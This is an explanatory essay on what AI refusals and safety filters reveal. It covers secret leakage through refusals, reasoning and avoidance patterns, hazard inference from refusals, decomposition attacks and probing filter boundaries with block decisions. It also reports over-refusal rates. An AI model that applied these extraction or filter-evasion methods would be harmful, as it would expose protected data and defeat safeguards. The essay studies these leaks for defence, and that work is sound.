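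A refusal doesn't necessarily disclose anything. When someone asks outright for the secret, a well-trained model may be about equally likely to refuse whatever the secret is. But Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, report that one model's behavior could serve as an oracle, meaning that an attacker could use its replies to work out the secret. If a model refused more often when a request contained part of its secret, for example, its chance of refusing a given request would depend on the secret. These would be answer-dependent refusals in the exact sense, and someone who didn't know the secret couldn't predict them.

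Most of the recent experiments look at other ways out, namely the wording of refusals and the model's answers to unrelated requests.

### Refusals that quote the secret

The 27 refusals in *Subjects, Not Authors* that quoted a protected value came from tests with certificates of origin, which are customs documents. The protected values were the names of exporters, buyers and producers. For example, if a user asks who the buyer is, the model might correctly refuse to answer but explain that it isn't allowed to disclose that the buyer is Company K.

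Such leaks occurred in about 3% of the adversarial trials. Three of the nine model configurations never leaked, and a few produced most of the leaks, so the finding that about half of the leaks were refusals may not hold for a different mix of models. In an earlier version of the study, where some trials included stray background information, 24 of the 39 leaks were refusals.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also restate a secret in that reasoning. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, wrote 500 scenarios, each with a password and a short confidential text that the model was to release only to a user who supplied the password. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused every user who didn't, but the reasoning summaries that Google gives developers often contained the password. The model had restated the rule,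 including the password, to work out whether it applied.

Developers can hide the reasoning from users, as Sam and colleagues suggest for critical applications. Their test may exaggerate the problem, because each rule stated its own password and the models date from 2025 or earlier. In the same test, GPT-4o never leaked a text to a user without the password, but it failed to release the text to about one in six users who had given the right one.

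### A number missing from harmless answers

A model can word its refusals perfectly and still disclose the secret elsewhere. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models random numbers to keep secret. They asked for the numbers directly 160 times, and no model revealed one. (Some models falsely replied that they had no secret code.)

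The researchers then made ordinary requests unrelated to the secret, such as for a list of random numbers, and trained a small language model to work out the secret from the answers. An attacker could produce the training examples without access to any real secret by giving the same commercial model made-up numbers to protect and recording its answers.

For two-digit secrets, the decoder recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against one in 100 by guessing. For four-digit secrets, it recovered 82% from Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, against one in 10,000 by guessing. For eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of the individual digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed nothing measurable for secrets of four or more digits.

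Fairoze and colleagues think the models disclose the number by avoiding it. Suppose a model is protecting a two-digit number and, when asked for random two-digit numbers, never gives that one but gives all the others equally often. After 300 numbers, about five others will also be missing by chance. After 500, fewer than one other will be missing on average, so the secret will usually be the only number missing. No single answer discloses anything, and a reviewer who searches the text for the secret won't find it. Flerov likewise drew his conclusion from what was missing from the physics journals.

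In practice, Opus 4.6 still gave the protected number about 37% as often as chance would predict, and models favour some numbers over others whatever the secret is, so the researchers needed a trained decoder. Across the eight models, those that avoided the number more also tended to disclose more. This correlation comes mainly from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Opus 4.6 disclosed more than GPT-5.4, even though it avoided its number slightly less.

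A second test gives stronger evidence that avoidance is the cause. The researchers put several numbers of the same length in the context and told the model to protect only one. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance but did no better than chance on the others, so the instruction to keep the number secret made it recoverable.

The wording of that order mattered too. The decoder did no better than chance when Opus 4.6 had a one-line instruction, but got 64% of the digits right when the model had a long, emphatic confidentiality policy. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely under every wording. These results don't show that a casual instruction is safer overall, since a model given one may disclose the secret more readily when someone asks for it outright.

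These recovery rates are the best the researchers achieved across many kinds of request and several decoders. Requests for many numbers as long as the secret disclosed the most, and requests for open-ended writing disclosed almost nothing. The attacker also has to know which model is in use and how long the secret is. Random digits are an unusually convenient secret, because every possible value is known in advance and the model can produce hundreds of them in a few replies.

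The same study includes a more realistic test, on facts that an assistant remembers about its user, such as a pregnancy. A decoder used Opus 4.6's output on routine tasks to predict which of 15 facts were in the context. It flagged 64% of the facts that were there and about 32% of those that weren't. If a fact is as likely to be present as absent, a flag therefore raises its probability from 50% to 67%. A judge that looked only for explicit mentions flagged 8% of the facts that were there and 2% of those that weren't. The output does leak information, but an observer would still be unsure about any particular fact, and the test covered only one user's profile. The decoder's successes also include facts that the model had repeated outright.

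### A word that shapes a story

The models disclosed secret numbers by avoiding them, but they more often drifted towards secret words. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked for a short story on any subject. One instruction was not to mention or hint at the word, and a stronger one was to avoid every theme and image connected with it. No story contained its secret word.

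A second copy of the model then read two stories, each written with a different secret word, and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. In a further test, the researchers told the second copy to look for topics the writer seemed to be avoiding.

| Model | Writer must not hint at the word | Writer must avoid all related themes | Same, with a reader looking for avoidance |
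|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 43% |

Under the first instruction, five of the seven models wrote stories that hinted at the secret word. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. A reader who picks the secret from two options with 79% accuracy learns only about a quarter of a bit, but some stories disclosed far more. With 20 guesses and no list to choose from, a reader named Opus 4.6's exact word in 14 of 30 attempts.

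Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did, so the models reading the stories weren't just recognising their own habits.

Most of the models hid the word better when told to. When Holtzman and West gave them a word without asking them to hide it, readers were right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.6, readers were right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

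With the stronger instruction, the reader's accuracy fell far below 50% in most cases, so it usually chose the wrong story. The correct story was so unlike the secret word that the other story seemed a better match. To hide "patience", for example, Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and then drives off at more than ninety. An observer who expects this can reverse the reader's choice, and would then be right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4.

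These stories clearly contain the information, but the last column suggests that a reader can't easily extract it without practice. Telling the reader to look for avoidance raised its accuracy above chance only for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. An attacker could learn when to reverse the reader's choice by having the model hide words the attacker already knows.

An instruction to avoid the subject protects the word much better from readers who have no candidates in mind than from readers with a short list. With 20 free guesses, readers without a list named the word in 45 of 210 attempts under the first instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

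Sonnet 4.6 produced the clearest example of a revealing gap. Told to avoid its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper", but it set the story for "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. Someone who knows this habit and sees one story set elsewhere should raise the probability of "lighthouse" from 7% to between 20% and 25%. If the other words lead to a lighthouse about three times in four, three stories in a row set elsewhere would raise it to roughly 80%. That estimate is rough because there was only one story per word, but as with the NSA's Persons A, B and C, an exception to the usual response can identify the secret.

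Single words resemble a company's confidential documents even less than digits do, and a story on any subject gives a model unusual freedom in what it writes. When the researchers asked for a five-paragraph essay, only Llama 4's essays pointed to the secret. With nouns drawn at random, readers' accuracy for the four models that had leaked most fell to between 60% and 70%. All the readers were models, so the study doesn't measure what a human reader would notice.

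### Why it is hard to write as if the secret weren't there

A model has to take account of a word to avoid it. Language models do this through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. Holtzman and West suspect that attention causes the leak. A story requires dozens of small choices, and when two settings are about equally likely, the secret can determine which one the model picks.

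The researchers tested this explanation by giving each model a second word to concentrate on instead of the secret. For Llama 4, the reader's accuracy on the real secret fell to chance, and the second word leaked at 71%. DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 improved less, and Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve. These results fit the explanation but don't show what happens inside the models.

Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that after a model is told not to mention something, its early layers suppress the forbidden word while a few attention components in the middle layers strengthen it. The word rebounded more when a long or related passage followed the instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models that give the forbidden word outright, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The instruction lowered the word's probability when the model avoided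 the word, but lowered it much less, or not at all, when the model failed. Both studies concern ordinary words that a model must not say, so they explain an outright slip more directly than a faint influence on a story.

The experiments suggest that having the secret word in the context pulls a story towards it, while the instruction to hide it pushes the story away. The output is neutral only if these two effects cancel exactly for every secret the model might hold. They can easily fail to cancel. Readers of GPT-5.4's stories were right 99% of the time with no instruction, 42% with the first instruction and 9% with the stronger one. With random numbers, the context seems to have little pull, so the instruction creates most of the leak.

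### Fixed refusals and output filters

A developer can prevent a refusal from quoting the secret by replacing every refusal with the same sentence. Some older models nearly did this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason and found that 72% had identical wording. Newer models vary their refusals and give reasons, which is more helpful to users with legitimate requests but also creates more chances to reveal the secret.

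A fixed refusal sentence hides only what the wording would disclose. The user still sees that the model refused, and the sentence has no effect on a list of numbers or a story. Giving the same reply every time can also hide which secret a model has while revealing that it has one, which is the kind of fact a Glomar response is meant to hide. In Holtzman and West's shortest task, a request for a short joke, Opus 4.6 told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words, so readers couldn't match jokes to words. But it never told that joke when it had no secret, so in this small sample the joke was a sure sign that the model had one.

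Another option is a program that checks each reply for the secret before the user sees it. This would catch refusals that quote the secret, but not the leaks that Fairoze and colleagues measured, because those replies reveal the protected number by leaving it out.

Such a program must also hold the secret to check for it, so its decision to block is again answer-dependent. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) tested an early design in which a separate component answered each user's question from a collection of secrets and withheld the main system's answer if the two answers were too similar. This cut the measured leakage from 0.43 to about 0.25 and the accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.65, although some of the lost accuracy was intended, since withheld secrets no longer counted as correct answers. Those systems copied short answers out of documents and were much simpler than today's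 chatbots, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the conflict between checking an answer against a secret and deciding without using the secret remains.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

The most dependable defence is never to give the model the secret, because its reply can't depend on a value it hasn't received. OWASP, a software security organisation that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues quote, warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and advises developers not to store passwords or access keys in it.

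*Subjects, Not Authors* tested this with the customs certificates. When the researchers only told the model to protect certain fields, the values still reached the model in all 105 cases, compared with none when a program deleted those fields first. In a related test, the models completed 219 of 220 harmless tasks both with and without the fields, so deletion didn't make them less useful.

Zero failures in 105 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%. These cases were also easy, because each secret was in a labelled field. The study included harder cases, where the secret was in free text or a scanned attachment, or could be derived from other fields. The secret leaked in all seven of the harder cases that the researchers could score automatically. Most confidential text resembles the harder cases, since letters and meeting minutes have no field marked "secret".

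Deletion can also reveal information. If the program removes a field only when it holds something sensitive, the model, and perhaps the user, can infer from the gap that there was something to remove. The program should delete the field from every record, including those where it is empty, just as an agency gives a Glomar response even when it has no files.

Some secrets only need to be checked, so they can be kept out of the conversation. In Sam and colleagues' scenarios, an ordinary program could compare the passwords and pass the confidential text to the model only after a match. The program's refusals would still depend on the password, but if every wrong guess gets the same reply, each refusal rules out only that guess, which reveals almost nothing about a long random password.

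Other secrets are harder to separate from the work. An assistant can't arrange a meeting without information from its user's calendar. A developer could still have one program read the calendar and pass only the free hours to the model that writes to outsiders, without the reasons the other hours are taken. The free hours disclose something too, but they are a short list of facts that an auditor can check against earlier answers, as it would for a database.

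If the model must have the secret, then to avoid leaking it, the model would have to write the same way whatever the secret was. Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train models to do this for a small, known set of values, for instance by making a protected PIN appear among random numbers as often as any other number. For ordinary text, nobody can list all the alternatives that the output should be equally consistent with. Facts that a model learned in training are harder still to protect, because a developer can't leave them out of the context.

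## Can a refusal tell a user which fact or route is the dangerous one?

Language models learn chemistry, biology and computing in training, and some of this knowledge could help someone do harm. Developers therefore train the models to refuse certain requests. Those refusals can reveal a hazard label, meaning which candidate on a list is the dangerous one.

The user reasons here as she would about a denied database query, but it is much less clear what the system is protecting. Alice's commission is a single number in a table, and an auditor can check whether the answers so far determine it. An auditor can't look up how dangerous a fact is, because that depends on what the reader already knows and what equipment she has, and several different sets of facts can lead to the same harm.

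The model may also be wrong about what is dangerous. An auditor that looks up the data has the true answer, whereas a model refuses because a request resembles those its developers trained it to refuse. Its refusal is evidence of what it treats as dangerous, which is an imperfect guide to what is dangerous. A refusal also discloses nothing if the hazard label is already public, perhaps printed on the bottle.

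### One hazard among eight

Suppose a user has a list of eight candidates, A to H, and knows only that exactly one is hazardous, so each has a 12.5% chance of being the hazardous one. The model refuses to explain the hazardous candidate with probability 0.9 and each harmless one with probability 0.1, and it makes each decision separately.

She asks about C and gets a refusal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that C is the hazard is now

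(0.9 × 0.125) / (0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875) = 56%

She then asks about the other seven, and the model explains them all. If C is the hazard, the model has responded as expected all eight times, which has a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%. If F is the hazard, the model has made two mistakes, refusing C and explaining F, which has a probability of 0.1² × 0.9⁶, or about 0.5%. The pattern is therefore 81 times as likely if C is the hazard as if F is. The same ratio holds for each of the other six candidates, so the probability that C is the hazard is 81/(81 + 7), or 92%.

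Over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, weakens both inferences:

| Share of harmless candidates refused | Chance that C is the hazard after a refusal on C | The same, after the model explains the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 20% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The last column understates how much over-refusal protects the hazard. A model that refuses half of the harmless candidates will refuse exactly one of the eight in only about 1 in 80 lists, while a model that refuses a tenth of them will do so in nearly half. The first model will more often refuse four or five. If it refuses four, each has a 22.5% chance of being the hazard.

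If the model refuses all eight, each candidate still has a 12.5% chance of being the hazardous one. A developer could make it a rule to refuse the whole group, though the user would still learn that the group is sensitive.

The example also depends on her having a short list. With 10,000 candidates and the same refusal rates as in the first row, the model would refuse about 1,000 harmless ones. The hazard would probably be among the refusals, but each refused candidate would have less than a 0.1% chance of being the hazard. She would have cut her list to about a tenth of its length and still have about 1,000 candidates to investigate.

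### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured this leak directly by giving a model a list with one hazard and checking whether an observer can identify it from the refusals. In the closest result, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues probed three models with a secret string in the system prompt, and two leaked information about it by refusing requests that contained a fragment of the string. An arbitrary string is a much more clearly defined target than a dangerous fact, because a fragment either matches or doesn't.

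However, researchers have measured both refusal rates in the example, but on different models and prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, although every request came from a legitimate defender. The rate was 6.6% for an open-source model and 19.5% for a safety-focused one.

Refusal rates for biology vary far more. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models identical biological research prompts. Three models refused only 0.6% of the prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests. Both the 10% and the 50% rows of the table therefore describe models that people use.

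*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful prompts. The model refused 83.1% of the time, gave partial help 10.9% of the time and complied 5.9% of the time. Its refusal rate is not far from the 0.9 in the example.

These rates suggest that a refusal is often informative, but not always in the direction a user would expect. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and only 51.9% of the borderline ones. If those rates applied to a list of seven benign candidates and one borderline one, a refusal would lower the chance that the refused candidate was the borderline one from 12.5% to about 11%. The user would need to know how often the model refuses each kind of prompt before she could interpret a refusal.

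Some of the noise is random. *The Instability of Safety* ran each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. The model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts, though for more than half of those it changed only occasionally. The figure fell to about 27% when a different model graded the replies, so some of the inconsistency comes from the grading.

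A user can overcome this noise by repeating the question, as with a database's random denials. If the model refuses half of all harmless requests but refuses at least nine of ten requests for C, the probability that C is the hazard rises from 12.5% to 91%.

Repeating a question doesn't help her if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. She would get that kind of refusal whenever she used the same words. She could allow for this by asking about all eight candidates in identical terms, so that only their names differed, but a refusal triggered by a harmless candidate's alarming name would still mislead her.

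Outsiders can also map a model's refusals systematically. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated crawler that searches for topics a model won't discuss. The researchers tested it on Tulu 3 8B, whose safety training data is public, so they could check the results. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 31 of the 36 forbidden topics. But a topic is much broader than a hazard label, so knowing that a model avoids one doesn't help someone choose between eight candidates within it.

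### "I don't know" and "I won't say"

A model may decline to explain C because it lacks information about C. Such a refusal is little evidence of whether C is dangerous, so a user who can't tell it from a deliberate refusal learns less each time the model declines.

Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals can look alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared them using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One question in each set asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, and another asks about something real but sensitive. The other two are near-copies of these that a model can safely answer. The researchers ran the questions through three small open models and a retrained version of each, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text.

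Both kinds of refusal shifted the activations in largely the same direction. Son and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the activations and scored them on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. A classifier for the signal common to both kinds scored about 0.45 above a version trained on scrambled labels. A classifier for the signal specific to one kind scored only about 0.11 above its scrambled-label version, and that signal appeared mainly in the later layers. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

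A chatbot's users can't see its activations, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well people can distinguish the two refusals from the text alone.

In principle, a user could find out by asking about a candidate she has made up. If the model replies that it has no record of the invented candidate but that it can't help with C, she can tell the two apart by the wording. If it gives the same reply to both, she could ask a harmless question about C, such as who discovered it, to see whether the model has any information about it. A developer could prevent this only by making the model refuse even harmless questions about C and everything else on the list.

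### Dangerous conclusions from safe answers

A model can also reveal dangerous knowledge through the questions it does answer. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a weaker model breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, puts them to a well-guarded model and combines the replies, so the guarded model never receives the forbidden question itself. The colleague who worked out Alice's commission from two permitted totals used much the same method on a database.

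Safety tests usually check whether any single reply is harmful, which would miss this. Glukhov and colleagues measure what the attacker learns instead. They used multiple-choice questions from a public set that stands in for hazardous knowledge, and recorded the probability that the attacking model gave to the correct option before and after the exchange. The leakage is

p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

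The first factor gives little weight to changes between tiny probabilities. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02, even though both are ninefold.

The test consisted of 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a filter had judged unsafe, so the guarded system would have blocked each one if asked outright. The best attacker scored an average of 0.95 on biology and 0.48 on chemistry, using at most six questions each time. With the same attacking model, a standard jailbreaking method, which tries to trick the guarded system into answering the forbidden question itself, scored 0.43 and 0.32. The difference in chemistry could be due to chance. The filters flagged the indirect attack about 0.3 times per attempt, compared with one or two times for the jailbreak.

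The later version, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), extended the test to 744 questions, including some on computer security, and again found that the indirect attack extracted more information. The attack still worked against a model that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The experts who wrote the questions did not consider them explicitly dangerous, so the results show that the method works on a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but they do not establish how much it would help with a real weapon.

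In this account, when a filter blocks a question, the attacking model gets an empty reply, discards it and uses only the answers to other questions. The scores therefore don't measure what an attacker could have inferred from which questions the filter blocked.

The defence proposed in the 2024 version goes further, and its proof assumes that refusals disclose no dangerous information. The system returns an empty reply at random, often enough to keep the expected leakage below a chosen limit. The assumption is reasonable if the system is equally likely to refuse every question. If it answers one question in five whatever the subject, nobody can learn anything from an empty reply, but legitimate users also lose four fifths of the model's value.

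Applying the random blanks only to suspicious questions would make such a system more useful, but the assumption would then fail because the blanks would cluster around the hazard. By Glukhov and colleagues' own formula, the refusal on C in the example scores 0.85, rising to 1.84 once the model has explained the other seven candidates. These scores are based on invented refusal rates, so they can't be compared with the measured scores, but they are clearly not zero.

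Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a defence that limits leakage must also limit what legitimate users can learn. If a researcher and a would-be poisoner need the answer to the same question, no filter can give the researcher much more information than it gives the poisoner. The same conflict arises over how much a model should reveal about C.

### What different replies disclose

Developers have been moving away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give other kinds of reply. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which made them easy to mislead. In one example, the older model o3 fully answered a request written in dry, technical language but refused a blunter request for the same information.

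The newer training focuses on whether the reply is safe. The model answers harmless requests in full. If a detailed answer would be risky, it gives a general one without practical instructions. If even that would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly says why and suggests an alternative. During training, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a reward equal to its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous reply gets no reward, however helpful. A flat refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward, and the model learns to explain its refusals.

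OpenAI compared two otherwise similar models, one trained in this way and one trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's replies as safe, against 87% of the second's. They found the first model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second's in 30%. This training may also make unsafe replies less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although those two models differ in many other ways.

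These are a company's evaluations of its own method, but other researchers are pursuing similar approaches. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its approach changes only the content of a refusal, not whether the model refuses.

Yuan and colleagues' evaluation asks whether the text of a reply could help someone do harm. It doesn't ask what a user could infer by comparing that reply with the model's replies about other candidates. The main kinds of reply differ considerably in this respect:

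| Reply about C | What the user learns |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | The model treats C differently from the candidates it explained |
| Refusal with a reason | The same, plus what kind of danger the model associates with C |
| Specific warning | The hazard label itself, and how to stay safe |
| Partial answer | Some general facts about C, and where the model stopped giving detail |

A stated reason makes a refusal more revealing if it helps rule out a mistaken refusal. Suppose the model from the first row of the earlier table always mentions a specific danger when it refuses the hazardous candidate, but does so in only a fifth of its mistaken refusals. A refusal on C that mentions such a danger raises the probability that C is hazardous to 87%, compared with 56% for an unexplained refusal. A reason that applies equally to all eight candidates, such as a policy on the whole class of substances,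 adds no information about which one is hazardous.

A refusal's explanation can also reveal new information. In Yuan and colleagues' example of a good refusal, GPT-5 lists the technical details it is withholding. The user had already asked for all of them, so he learned nothing new from the list. If the model had added a detail he hadn't thought of, he would have learned what else he needed to find out. The refusals in *Subjects, Not Authors* that quoted a protected name went wrong in a similar way, by being too specific about what they were withholding.

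A specific warning deliberately reveals what is dangerous. This is often the right decision, because far more people store, clean up or accidentally mix dangerous substances than want to misuse them, and they can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. The warning adds little risk if the hazard is already public knowledge. It adds more if the hazard is obscure and the people who might misuse it outnumber those who come across it by accident, but that combination is probably rare.

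A partial answer is harder to assess. If the model described all eight candidates in equally general terms, none would stand out. But OpenAI's training rewards full answers to harmless requests, so the model will tend to explain the other seven in detail and C in less detail. A careful user could notice the difference, but many probably wouldn't, because a short answer doesn't look like a refusal. Chinese internet users similarly blamed slow pages on a bad connection.

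*RefusalBench* hints that the form of a reply can reveal information. It counts partial help and indirect refusals as soft responses, and it found that models shifted from these to outright refusals as the prompts became riskier. A user who knew this could take a blunt refusal as a stronger sign of danger than an evasive one. But the pattern is an average over many models and may not hold for the one she is using.

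### How much is a hazard label worth?

This leak probably doesn't matter much in practice. Most hazard labels are easy to find, because manufacturers, regulators and textbooks publish warnings. A user could also ask the model which of the eight candidates is dangerous, and it would often tell her for safety reasons. If it does, its refusal to explain C reveals nothing new. The leak matters only for hazards that are hard to identify by other means and that the model would refuse to name.

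Knowing which candidate is dangerous is also very different from being able to use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with difficult laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models ran without safety classifiers.

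The main test was whether participants could complete the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). About 94% of all participants failed, even though they knew what they were supposed to make and had a fully equipped laboratory.

Participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Those with language models submitted their first requests sooner but chose correctly at about the same rate as the others, partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, which suggests that they lacked practical technique more than facts.

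The models in the trial may still have helped, and newer ones may help more. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

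The trial can't show how much difference a hazard label makes, because every participant already had the equivalent of one. It is strong evidence that a label is not enough for a beginner, but it doesn't show how much a label would help someone who already has the skills.

Suppose a trained chemist has the list of eight candidates and investigates them one by one until she finds the hazard. Without any hints, she will investigate 4.5 on average. If the model has refused to explain C but explained the rest, she can start with C and will investigate only 1.3 on average. If each investigation takes a month of laboratory work, the refusals have saved her about three months.

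She could also get explanations of all eight candidates from a model that refuses almost nothing, and use a stricter model's refusals to tell which explanation to focus on. This is useful only if the permissive model can't identify the hazard itself.

A trained chemist is also more likely than most people to know the label already or to be able to work it out from the literature. The leak is therefore probably most useful when the user's skills come from a neighbouring field, or when the hazard is so new that few specialists have heard of it. But a model is less likely to have learned about very new hazards in training, so its refusals may be least reliable in some of the cases where the leak would be most useful.

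## What does a safety filter disclose each time it blocks a request?

Besides training a model to refuse, many developers run a safety filter, a separate classifier that blocks requests or replies it scores as harmful. Each time the filter blocks a request or lets it through, the user learns which side of the filter's boundary that request falls on. Unlike the user with eight candidates, who wanted to find out which one was dangerous, an attacker who already knows that C is dangerous wants to find a request about C that the filter doesn't block.

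A safety filter's secret is the boundary between the requests it blocks and those it allows. This boundary is harder to protect than a salary in a database, because an auditor can decide whether to answer a query without looking at the salaries, but a filter has to use its boundary to decide. Making the decisions simulatable, so that users could predict them, doesn't help, because anyone who could predict all of them would already know the boundary. A filter with a secret boundary therefore discloses a little of it through use, and the developer can only limit how much.

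### What error messages gave away in cryptography

Cryptographers met a similar problem in the 1990s. Encryption software often adds padding, extra characters in a fixed format, to a message. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some servers' error messages disclosed whether a message had correctly formed padding once decrypted. An attacker without the key learned one yes-or-no fact about the hidden text from each reply, and could recover the text by collecting enough of these facts. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay found a similar leak in another widely used kind of encryption.

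Both attacks worked without breaking the cipher, because the servers revealed information by reporting different failures differently. To hide these differences, designers made servers return the same error whatever had gone wrong. To stop Bleichenbacher's attack, servers also replaced a malformed message with random data and continued, so that the exchange failed later in the same way as any other failed exchange.

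Identical messages did not hide bad padding, because a server that found it had slightly less work to do and replied a little sooner. Designers removed most of this timing difference, but in 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson showed that the tiny remaining variation could still reveal text.

Developers of safety filters can only partly copy the uniform error message that servers use to hide padding errors. Honest users of a server almost never send malformed padding, so a vague error message rarely affects them. A safety filter, however, sometimes blocks honest users by mistake, and they want to know why. A uniform message can hide the reason for a block, but it still reveals that the filter blocked the request, as a model's fixed refusal sentence does.

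### How much each decision can disclose

As with other refusals, *k* decisions to block or allow a request can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities, so an attacker needs at least ten decisions to identify one filter rule among 1,024.

The developer could blur the decisions by flipping a share *p* of them at random. Each decision then discloses at most

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which gives these limits:

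| Share of decisions flipped | Most that one decision can disclose | Decisions needed to pick one rule from 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | At least 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | At least 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | At least 53 |
| 50% | Nothing | No number is enough |

Adding noise to the filter's decisions slows an attacker down, but it stops him only if the decisions become completely random. As with random denials in databases, he can average out the errors by repeating a request, or by rewording it if the filter always gives the same request the same decision.

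Noise that flips a tenth of the decisions would also let through one harmful request in ten and block one harmless request in ten, which no developer would accept. If a developer added only false blocks, an attacker would still know for certain that every request that gets through is on the permitted side, which is the half of the information the attacker most wants.

For the same reason, the 2ᵏ limit is less reassuring than it looks. An attacker can succeed by finding one harmful request that the filter lets through, without mapping the boundary. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack using only block decisions had defeated filters from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

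### What the filters do and what they cost

Anthropic trains its filters, called constitutional classifiers, on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to permit and what to restrict. The company calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one classifier checked each request and another checked the reply as the model wrote it.

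The first prototype was hard to get past, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model's own training blocked only 14%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000.

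The newer system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented, works in two stages. A simple probe reads the model's activations and scores every exchange at almost no extra cost. If the score is high, a more capable classifier looks at the request and the reply together. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000. More than 99% of the exchanges that first looked suspicious would therefore have gone through. (The filter ran in the background during this test.)

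Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation, and describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so by that comparison the new system refuses about a third less. Its computing overhead fell much further, to 3.5% of the older design's.

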